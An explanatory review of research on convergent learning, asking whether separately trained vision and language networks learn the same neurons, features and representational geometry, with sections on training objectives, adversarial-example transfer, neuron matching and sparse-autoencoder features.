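# Convergent Learning: Whether Different Architectures and Training Objectives Produce Shared Representations

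## Representations, training objectives and adversarial examples

Convergent learning is the hypothesis that independently trained neural networks come to represent their inputs in largely the same way. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, that are set by training on many examples. If the hypothesis is right, what researchers learn about the inside of one network should hold for others they have never examined. The hypothesis might also help explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another. Such attacks transfer even between the image models DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained very differently.

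In the simplest case, the networks have the same design and training photographs and differ only in their random starting weights. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four such networks in *Convergent Learning*, which gave the hypothesis its name. The four labelled between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of new photographs correctly. Such similar scores could mean that the networks all learned to detect the same edges, textures and shapes, or that each learned different cues that work about as well.

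### Layers, activations and representations

A network consists of layers applied in turn. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, writes this as $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$. Layer 1 takes the pixel values, layer 2 takes the output of layer 1, and so on up to layer $L$, which gives the prediction. Each layer contains neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a non-linear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The output is the neuron's activation.

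The representation of an image at a layer with $D$ neurons is the vector of their $D$ activations, or equivalently a point in $D$-dimensional space. Stacking the vectors for $N$ images gives a matrix $R$ with one row per image and one column per neuron. To compare two networks, researchers usually start by computing such a matrix for each network on the same images.

A feature is a property of the input that the network computes, such as an edge at a certain angle. A network may represent a feature with a single neuron or with a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons and those that most strongly activated random combinations of neurons. The images for a given combination had about as much in common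 as the images for a given neuron. A search for shared features that compares only single neurons could therefore miss many of them.

A network's architecture is the layout of its layers and connections. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, slide small filters across the image, so the same detector operates at every position. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, turns each patch into a vector, and repeatedly updates every vector with information from the others. The random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. It determines the initial weights and other random parts of training, such as the order of the examples.

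### What training asks for

The training objective is the quantity that training minimises. For each small batch of examples, the training procedure calculates how the objective would change with each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the objective.

In supervised classification, a person has labeled each image. The last layer outputs a probability for every class, and the objective, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) object in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* that supervision with labels often reduces a rich image to a single concept out of a few thousand categories. Self-supervised methods need no labels because they construct the target from the image itself.

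One way to do so is contrastive learning. SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered views of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. For a view $i$ with partner $j$ the objective is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

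Here $z$ is the vector that a small add-on network computes from the representation, sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how heavily the closest competitors count. The loss falls when the two views of one photograph lie close together and the other $2(N-1)$ views in the batch lie far away. Chen and colleagues discard the add-on network after training and keep the representation. The choice of alterations strongly affects what the network learns. Distorting the colours helped a great deal, and Chen and colleagues suspected this was because crops of one photograph tend to share a distribution of colours, so a network could otherwise match them on colour alone.

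The masked autoencoder (MAE), described in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021), is trained by masked-image prediction. It hides a random 75 per cent of an image's patches, passes the rest through the main network, and uses a small second network to predict the missing pixels. Training minimises the mean squared error on the hidden patches. The hidden proportion has to be high because the model could otherwise fill in a missing patch from its neighbours without learning about objects or scenes.

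A third approach is self-distillation, used in Caron and colleagues' DINO. Two networks of identical architecture, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of one image, and training moves the student's output towards the teacher's. Only the student receives small crops, so it has to match the teacher's output for a larger part of the image. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1 during training. The two networks could satisfy the objective by giving the same output for every image. To prevent this, DINO subtracts a running mean from the teacher's outputs and then sharpens them.

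*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) adds a second term to the training objective, which requires the student to match the teacher's output for patches that only the teacher receives. The training set holds 142 million images, many of them picked from 1.2 billion web images because they resembled pictures in curated collections such as ImageNet, the labelled set on which most of these comparisons run. The objective uses no labels, but human choices shaped the data.

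In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's image and text networks together on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. A batch of $N$ pairs has $N^2$ possible combinations of image and text, and training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the rest. This is close to SimCLR's objective, with a caption in place of the second view. Because captions leave out much of what an image contains, this substitution changes which features help the networks match images to text.

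Most work on image models calls learning from images paired with text weak supervision. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) explain this term as training on annotations derived from the images' metadata. Radford and colleagues found the terminology "even seemingly contradictory", because four earlier papers that learned from such pairs had described their methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised respectively. According to Zong, Mac Aodha and Hospedales (2023), in *Self-Supervised Multimodal Learning*, CLIP is a supervised method, with the pairing as the supervision, but people often call it self-supervised because the pairs cost nothing to collect. A claim about "self-supervised models" therefore covers a different set of models depending on whether CLIP counts as one.

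### Linear probes

SimCLR, MAE and DINOv2 produce representations and no class labels, so researchers usually use a linear probe to find out what the representations contain. The probe, described in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), takes the activations $h$ of a layer and computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, a probability for each class. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$ while the network stays frozen. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probe's error fell from 99 per cent on the raw input to 31 per cent at the last block. Later layers cannot hold more information about the image than earlier ones, so the error fell because a linear classifier could use a larger share of that information.

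Caron and colleagues list ImageNet probe scores of 69.1 per cent for SimCLR on a ResNet-50 and 76.8 on a version four times as wide, against 79.3 for a supervised ResNet-50. In 2025, Siméoni and colleagues reported that self-supervised models had reached the same plateau on ImageNet as other models.

Equal linear-probe scores are weak evidence that two models' representations have converged. He and colleagues' MAE scored 73.5 per cent with a linear probe, 81.0 when they retrained only the last block on labels, and 84.9 when they retrained the whole network. MoCo v3, a contrastive model, scored higher than MAE on the linear probe but lower once even one block was retrained. MAE's representation therefore contained useful information that a linear classifier could not extract, and two models with the same probe score may differ greatly in the information the probe misses.

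### Adversarial examples and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy and colleagues. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \arg\max_i f^i(x + \delta) \neq y$$

The first condition limits the change to any single pixel value to $\varepsilon$, and the second requires the highest-scoring class to be wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed an ImageNet classifier's answer with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the smallest change an 8-bit image can encode on the scale that the network used. Their method sets $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$, where $J$ is the training objective. This moves every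 pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the error. Stronger attacks take many small steps of this kind and bring the total change back within the limit after each one.

An attack in this form is untargeted, since any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong answer $y^t$, so it requires $\arg\max_i f^i(x + \delta) = y^t$. Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted problem of finding the smallest change that produces a given label, and got a network to classify a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches.

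Both definitions require a model that outputs classes. For a self-supervised network, the attacker can first attach a linear probe, much as Szegedy and colleagues did when they trained a car detector on the frozen features of a network trained on unlabeled YouTube images. CLIP doesn't need a probe, because its text network turns class names into a linear classifier. In both cases the attack acts on the representation and a classifier together, so the result may depend on both.

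An adversarial example transfers when it fools a model other than the one it was made for. The attacker computes the perturbation $\delta$ on a source model and tries it on a target model. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define the fooling rate as $Q/P$, where $P$ is the number of examples that fool the source and $Q$ is the number of those that also fool the target. Their formula does not require the target to classify the unaltered image correctly, so the fooling rate is hard to interpret without the target's accuracy on unaltered images.

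The early results showed that adversarial examples transfer only partially, and more in one direction than the other. Szegedy and colleagues trained two small networks on handwritten digits, with 100 and 200 neurons in each hidden layer (a layer between input and output). Examples made for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3 per cent of the time, while those made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6 per cent of the time. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network.

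Targeted transfer is better evidence of convergence than untargeted transfer. With a thousand classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any of the 999 wrong labels, and it counts as transferring even if the source and target models output different ones. Some untargeted transfer would occur even if the target model were merely fragile, but such a model is much less likely to output the attacker's chosen label by chance.

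### Why the weights cannot be compared directly

The obvious way to find out whether two networks have learned the same thing would be to lay their weights side by side. This fails, and the reason is visible in the formula for a network with one hidden layer:

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Each term belongs to one neuron, with incoming weights $w_j$, bias $b_j$, outgoing weights $a_j$ and non-linear function $\sigma$. Because the order of the terms does not affect their sum, renumbering the neurons leaves the function the same for every input, provided that each neuron keeps its own weights and bias. In deeper networks the same holds for each hidden layer separately. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) credits this observation to Hecht-Nielsen (1990).

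Suppose that in one network neuron 1 detects vertical edges and neuron 2 detects horizontal ones, and that a second network is identical except that these two neurons are swapped. The networks compute the same function, but their weights look far apart when compared one by one, and averaging them yields two identical neurons that detect neither kind of edge properly. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) counts $(N!)^K$ equivalent orderings for a network with $K$ hidden layers of $N$ neurons, which is about 13 trillion for two layers of ten. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the function unchanged. Independently trained networks end up far apart in their weights while computing similar functions, and *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) cites work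 suggesting that many of them may be close once their neurons are reordered.

Comparing representations by the similarities between every pair of images avoids the ordering problem, because each similarity is a sum over a layer's neurons and does not depend on their order. Other changes to a network can alter these similarities without altering its output. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) add neurons whose outgoing weights are zero, or duplicate and rescale existing ones, and adjust the rest so that the output stays the same. They built pairs of very small networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. They also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the solution with the smallest weights removes this freedom. Whether trained networks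 share representations therefore depends largely on which solutions training tends to find, and only experiments on trained networks can settle that. If these networks do have similar representations, their equal performance does not by itself explain the similarity.

### Three senses of "the same representation"

Two networks may have the same features. In the strictest sense, this means that every neuron in one has a counterpart in the other that responds to the same images in the same way, so the two activation matrices have the same columns in a different order. In looser senses, the match can be between directions or small groups of neurons.

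Different networks may also arrange their inputs in the same way, placing the same images close together and the same images far apart. This can happen even when no neuron in one network matches a neuron in another. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, one responding to fur and one to wheels. Rotating the layer's activation space by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to a mixture of fur and wheels, but leaves the distance between any two images unchanged.

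Two representations may also be interchangeable in use, meaning that the later layers of one network can work with the other's representation after a simple conversion, typically a linear one. Multiplying the wheel neuron's activations by a hundred can move neighbouring images far apart, but a following layer can undo the change with a single division. Klabunde and colleagues describe a dispute over how much this reversibility should matter. Raghu and colleagues had argued that representations related by an invertible linear map are equivalent because the next layer could reverse the map. Kornblith and colleagues replied that, by that standard, all full-rank representations are equivalent when a layer has more neurons than there are test images. A convincing test of interchangeability therefore has to check the conversion on images that were not used to fit it.

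When two representations match exactly in one sense, they also match in the weaker senses. Reordering neurons preserves all distances between inputs, and a rotation, which also preserves them, is a linear map that a later layer can undo. The converse does not hold. Real networks match only approximately, and then even the original implication can fail. For example, two networks can share every feature but have different distances between inputs if one has several copies of a neuron that the other has once, because the distances count each copy separately.

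## Do separately trained networks learn the same neurons and features?

The most direct way to look for shared features is to take each neuron in one network and search another network for a neuron that responds to the same images. Li and colleagues did this with their four networks, all versions of AlexNet that differed only in random seed. AlexNet is an early image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They ran the ImageNet validation images through every network and recorded the activations. In a convolutional layer they treated each filter as one neuron, with an activation at every position in every image.

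For neuron $i$ in one network and neuron $j$ in the same layer of another, they computed the correlation

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(X_i - \mu_i)(Y_j - \mu_j)]}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

where $X_i$ and $Y_j$ are the two neurons' activations, $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means that the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The scale of the activations makes no difference, so a neuron whose output is always double that of its counterpart still scores 1. Correlation can miss non-linear relations, so the team repeated the matching with mutual information, which detects them. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

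### Matching neurons one by one

Neurons can be paired using these correlations in two ways. Best-match assignment pairs each neuron in the first network with its most correlated neuron in the second, even if several neurons share a partner. One-to-one matching uses every neuron exactly once and chooses the pairing with the highest total correlation. For most neurons in the first layer, the two methods picked the same partner. The best pairs had correlations near 1, but the worst had correlations near 0.3 even under best-match assignment, so some neurons had no close counterpart.

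Agreement also depended on depth, falling from the first convolutional layer to the fourth and recovering only partly in the fifth. The share of neurons with no partner above a correlation of 0.5 was 17 per cent in the first layer, 37 in the second, 63 in the third, 92 in the fourth and 75 in the fifth. The paper names the first and fifth layers as the best matched in one place and the first and second in another. The figures show that the first and second matched best.

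One-to-one matching can understate how much two networks agree. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that uses six filters for human faces and another that uses five. The two sets span the same subspace, so weighted sums of either set can produce the same responses. One-to-one matching pairs five of the six filters with similar ones and leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. Suppose each face filter has a correlation of 0.9 with its closest counterpart, and the leftover pair has a correlation of 0.1. Best-match assignment then gives an average of 0.9, while one-to-one matching gives $(5 \times 0.9 + 0.1)/6 \approx 0.77$, although both networks represent faces equally well.

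Best-match assignment avoids this problem but still compares single neurons. Suppose four neurons in one network each respond to a different feature, the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and a neuron in the other network responds to the sum of all four features. That neuron's correlation with each of the four is $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$, so it would just fail to count as matched, even though the four together predict it perfectly.

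### Matching groups of neurons

To find such cases, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron's activation from a weighted sum of the activations in the same layer of another network. Training minimised the squared error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes most weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons was enough to predict each neuron fairly well. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 was enough, and the penalty raised the error only slightly, from 0.372 to 0.392.

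The method did not work in the three deeper layers. Without any penalty, the error there was between 0.434 and 0.484, close to its level under the strongest penalty, which should suppress nearly all the weights. In the fifth layer, the error was slightly higher without a penalty than under the strongest one. The unpenalized model could have used the same weights as the penalized one, so its higher error points to a problem with the fit. The team could not tell whether the deeper features differed between networks or the prediction had failed for some other reason.

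They also looked for groups with spectral clustering, which treats the neurons of both networks as points in a graph and their correlations as link strengths. It divides the graph into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. If $W$ is the matrix of all correlations within and between the networks, and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the method computes the eigenvectors of $D - W$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Neurons in the same group have similar values in these eigenvectors, so a standard clustering algorithm can then separate the groups. One group in the second layer contained four neurons from one network and three from the other, all responding to green objects, which is a real example of the situation described with the six and five face filters.

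The paper reaches four conclusions:

1. Networks reliably learn some features, but other features appear in one network and not in another.
2. Groups of neurons span low-dimensional subspaces that the networks share, while the individual neurons that span them (the basis vectors) differ.
3. Some features have a neuron to themselves, and others are spread over a few neurons.
4. Average activations differ by a factor of ten to a hundred within a layer, yet the overall distribution of these averages is almost identical across networks.

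The fourth conclusion applies to the distribution of average activations, not to particular neurons. A second-layer neuron that responds to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar neurons in two others averaged about 27.

The second conclusion matters most for convergent learning because, if it is right, two networks could hold the same information in a layer where few of their neurons match. However, the evidence for it comes mainly from the first two layers, where single neurons also match best.

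### A stricter test of shared subspaces

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, turned the idea of a shared subspace into an exact definition. They write each neuron as a vector $z$ of its activations over a set of inputs. A group of neurons $X$ in one network matches a group $Y$ in another, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if every neuron $x$ in $X$ satisfies

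$$\mathrm{dist}(z_x, \mathrm{span}(z_Y)) \le \varepsilon \, \|z_x\|$$

and every neuron in $Y$ satisfies the same condition with the groups exchanged. For example, suppose one network has neurons with vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the other has $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The second neurons do not match each other, but each pair spans the whole plane, so the pairs match as groups.

To find the largest match between the two networks' layers, the algorithm starts with all the neurons in both layers. It removes any neuron that the remaining neurons in the other layer cannot reproduce within the tolerance, and repeats this until every remaining neuron passes. The similarity of the two layers is the fraction of neurons left.

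Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different seeds for each of several convolutional architectures in the VGG and ResNet families. In most convolutional layers, the similarity between networks was very low, and in deep networks it was almost zero. It was higher near the input and often near the output, which they attributed to the networks sharing the same images and correct answers. Even there, the matches mostly involved large groups of neurons, and almost no single neuron or small group had a counterpart in another network.

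This is evidence against a strong form of convergent learning, but the test is strict. With a tolerance of 0.3, for instance, the other network's neurons must account for at least 91 per cent of the squared length of a neuron's activation vector ($1 - 0.3^2$). Removing one neuron can also lead to the removal of others, because the remaining neurons must then be matched without it. The test also counts every neuron equally, however little it contributes to the network's output. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks had learned different representations or subspace matching was a poor measure of similarity.

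### Do individual neurons matter?

If networks shared only subspaces, the direction of each neuron within the subspace might be arbitrary. This is the case in a network without non-linear functions. Such a network with two layers computes $W_2 W_1 x$, and for any rotation $O$,

$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 O^{-1})(O W_1)\,x$$

so the second layer can undo any rotation of the first. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether real networks have the same freedom. They took a convolutional network that classified 92 per cent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They then applied a random rotation to one layer before its non-linear function, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it. The retrained layers could not make up for the rotation. When the team rotated and froze one layer after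 another, the error rose about as much as if those layers had never been trained.

The network therefore has what researchers call a privileged basis, meaning that the directions of individual neurons matter, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. Networks could still arrive at different bases. To check this, Brown and colleagues paired the neurons of two networks one to one to maximize their total covariance, and averaged the resulting score over all layers. The score hardly changed as they made a ResNet-20 up to 32 times wider. At every width except the narrowest, two trained networks scored lower than two networks with random weights. Training did not bring the networks to a common basis, and many different bases supported the same accuracy.

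Some of the agreement that Li and colleagues found between AlexNet networks, especially in the first layer, may not come from learning. Two untrained networks already have somewhat similar neurons, because they have the same architecture and receive the same images, and Li and colleagues did not subtract this baseline similarity.

Brown and colleagues also copied the first two blocks of layers from one trained network into a second network, froze those blocks and trained the rest from new random weights. Neurons in the later layers of the two networks then matched much better. Much of the disagreement in later layers may therefore come from small differences in the early layers that the later ones build on.

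### Neurons that recur across networks

Even when the average score is low, a minority of neurons may appear in nearly every network. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) searched for such neurons in eight vision models that differed in both architecture and training. Five were image-recognition models: a supervised ResNet-50, two DINO models, a masked autoencoder and CLIP. The other three were generators, which produce images from random noise.

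They compared each recognition model with a generator on 1,600 images the generator had made. For every pair of neurons, from any layers, they computed the correlation across all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five most correlated neurons. Then they looked for generator neurons with a partner in every recognition model. After merging near-duplicates, they typically found around 50 shared concepts. Some were objects or parts of objects, such as a fish or a hand, and others were simpler properties, such as contours and shading.

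These results show that some neurons recur even across models with very different training objectives, such as CLIP and DINO. But around 50 concepts is few for networks with thousands of neurons each. The rule also sets no minimum correlation, and a correlation can reflect context. For example, in one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, the matched neurons for "tongue" were active where the tongue would usually be.

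Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, added the baseline that earlier studies lacked. They trained no new models but compared five existing copies of GPT-2, an early language model, that differed only in their seed. Over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), they found each neuron's best correlation with any neuron in each of the other copies. They then repeated the search after randomly rotating the other copy's layers, which preserves the information in a layer but scrambles its neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is the difference between the two results, averaged over the copies:

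$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{\,m}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other copies, $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation after rotation. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (1.27 per cent) had an excess correlation above 0.5. In GPT2-small, the share was 4.16 per cent.

These few neurons were also active rarely but strongly, and most had a clear interpretation. One was active almost only when the previous token contained a comma, and another in medical texts. By contrast, the activations of the remaining neurons mostly followed a bell curve, as one would expect from neurons that mix many features.

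In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied how the number of recurring neurons changes with network size. They tightened the 2023 rule by requiring two neurons to be each other's most correlated neuron. In pairs of Pythia language models that differed only in their random seed, 517 of 3,072 neurons (17 per cent) matched in the smallest model and 5,178 of 98,304 (5 per cent) in the largest. Untrained models of the same sizes gave only 51 to 143 matches, so the rule produces few matches by chance.

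The number of matches grew roughly as $N^{0.68}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons. A network with ten times as many neurons therefore has about five times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match falls by about half. For matches between different families of language models, with up to about 30 billion parameters, the exponents ranged from 0.5 to 0.7.

Dravid and colleagues explain this slow growth as competition between features for a limited number of neurons. In their model, feature $r$ has an importance $w_r$ proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and $s_r$ measures how cleanly a single neuron represents it. The network maximises

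$$\sum_r w_r \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean feature cleaner brings less and less benefit. The solution is $s_r = (r_0/r)^\beta - 1$ for features up to a cut-off rank $r_0$, and zero for the rest. Inserting this into the constraint shows that $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, which is slower than $N$. The number of features with a neuron largely to themselves therefore rises, but most neurons still hold mixtures that differ from network to network. The model takes for granted that the networks share one ranking of features. It can explain how the number of matches grows, but not why the networks agree in the first place.

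Although few neurons recur, disabling them sharply reduced the language models' performance. One of these neurons responds so selectively to the programming language JavaScript that it could be used to identify JavaScript almost perfectly in a mixed collection of code.

The same growth pattern appeared in vision models, including DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. When Dravid and colleagues compared both with the same image generators, the number of generator neurons that had a partner in each rose with model size. Self-supervised and weakly supervised models therefore have some neurons in common, although these make up a smaller share of the total as the models grow.

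### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Single neurons may be the wrong unit to compare, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Sparse autoencoders are a tool for separating such features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network, whose own weights stay fixed. From an activation vector $h$ it computes

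$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$. The vector $z$ usually has many more entries than $h$, but only a few of them can be non-zero for any one input. Some autoencoders enforce this by penalizing the size of the entries, while TopK autoencoders keep only the $k$ largest. Each entry of $z$ has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in the original network's activation space. Researchers call the entries of $z$ latents or features, so a feature in this literature is whatever the autoencoder has isolated, for example adverbs of frequency such as "often".

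If a network had one true set of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired the latents one to one, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both pairings. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared for a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent for a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in one autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight.

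Both autoencoders in each pair were trained on the same network, so these differences come entirely from the autoencoders. Low overlap between the autoencoders of two different networks is therefore weak evidence that the networks differ. Many of the latents that appeared only once were easy to interpret, so a clear interpretation does not show that a feature is universal.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied latents that fail to reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable,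 reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Removing unstable latents harmed reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even after the team adjusted for how rarely unstable latents are active. When the team trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared.

Together, the unstable latents spanned nearly the same subspace from one run to another, so they were not simply noise. This subspace had fewer dimensions than the one spanned by the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, using 80 features that pointed in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane has only two dimensions, so there are many equally good ways to describe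 20 directions within it. Li and colleagues had reported the same pattern for neurons, with a shared subspace but a different basis in each run. The artificial data show that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not that it produces all of those in GPT-2.

Fewer studies compare autoencoder features across networks. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) paired features from different language models by how strongly their activations correlated, and found that the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models. Because the comparison covers only features that already correlate, it gives little evidence of how many features the models share.

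*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single set of latents for four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each latent has to represent the same thing in all four. The shared latents explained 96.6 per cent as much of the variance in the models' activations as separate autoencoders did. The shared latents' activations also correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of latents trained separately and paired afterwards.

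The higher correlation is partly a product of the method, since training rewards latents that help reconstruct one model's activations from another's. The small drop in reconstruction quality is better evidence of convergence. If the four models had represented very different features, a shared set of the same size should have described each of them much less well. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared set can be learned for these four models, and many other sets might work equally well.

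### How much the result depends on the matching rule

The matched share in these studies ranges from almost nothing to more than four fifths.

| Study | Comparison | Rule and threshold | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | AlexNet, two seeds | Partner with correlation above 0.5 | 83% of neurons in layer 1, 8% in layer 4 |
| Wang and colleagues | VGG and ResNet, five seeds | Groups that reproduce each other within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Almost none in most convolutional layers of deep networks |
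| *Rosetta Neurons* | Eight vision models | Each among the other's top five, no minimum correlation | About 50 concepts |
| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT-2, five seeds | Correlation more than 0.5 above a rotated baseline | 1.3% (medium), 4.2% (small) |
| Dravid and colleagues | Pythia, two seeds | Each the other's top match, no minimum correlation | 17% (smallest) to 5% (largest) |
| Paulo and Belrose | Autoencoders on one network, two seeds | One-to-one, cosine of at least 0.7 in encoder and decoder | 42% (Pythia-160M), 30% (Llama 3 8B) |
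| Gerasimov and colleagues | Autoencoders on one network, 96 seeds | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of runs | 52% |

The proportion of neurons that match across networks depends heavily on the matching rule. In Pythia-160M, Gurnee and colleagues counted 1.26 per cent of neurons as universal, while Dravid and colleagues matched 8.6 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues required a high correlation, whereas Dravid and colleagues accepted mutual nearest neighbours, which can have a low correlation as long as no other neuron does better. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled threshold exists. Trends are more reliable than any single percentage. When Dravid and colleagues also accepted lower-ranked neighbours, they found more matches, but the number of matches still grew more slowly than the size of the network.

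For autoencoders, the method of pairing latents hardly changes the stable share. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share when they let several latents have the same partner, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on nearly all matched latents. The threshold matters more, and raising it lowers the stable share for every type of autoencoder. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, so one accounts for only about half of the other's squared length.

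The share of stable latents also depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. On the same GPT-2 layer and with the same threshold, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81 per cent of latents were stable in an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty, against 52 per cent in the TopK version. The more stable autoencoder reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 83 per cent of their variance instead of 89. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap fell as they added latents. The share of matched features therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as the network, so shares from different autoencoders are not directly comparable.

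## Measuring whether two networks arrange inputs the same way

Researchers can compare how two networks relate inputs to one another, without searching for matching neurons or latents. They measure how similar one network's representations of two photographs are, repeat this for every pair of photographs, do the same for the second network, and compare the two tables of similarities. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) took this idea from neuroscience in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Neuroscientists had used such tables to compare brain areas, individuals and species. A table for $N$ inputs has $N$ rows and $N$ columns however many neurons the layer has, so the method works for layers of different widths.

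### Four measures

In the formulas below, $X$ and $Y$ are the activation matrices of two layers for the same $N$ inputs, after subtracting each column's mean.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is the closest of the four to neuron matching. It finds a weighted sum of the neurons in $X$ and a weighted sum of the neurons in $Y$ whose values correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on:

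$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i} \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\; Yv_i), \qquad \bar\rho = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \rho_i$$

Here $c$ is the number of dimensions in the smaller layer. The average $\bar\rho$ is 1 if weighted sums of one layer's neurons can reproduce every neuron in the other. Applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change $\bar\rho$, because adjusting the weights $w_i$ and $v_i$ can cancel the map.

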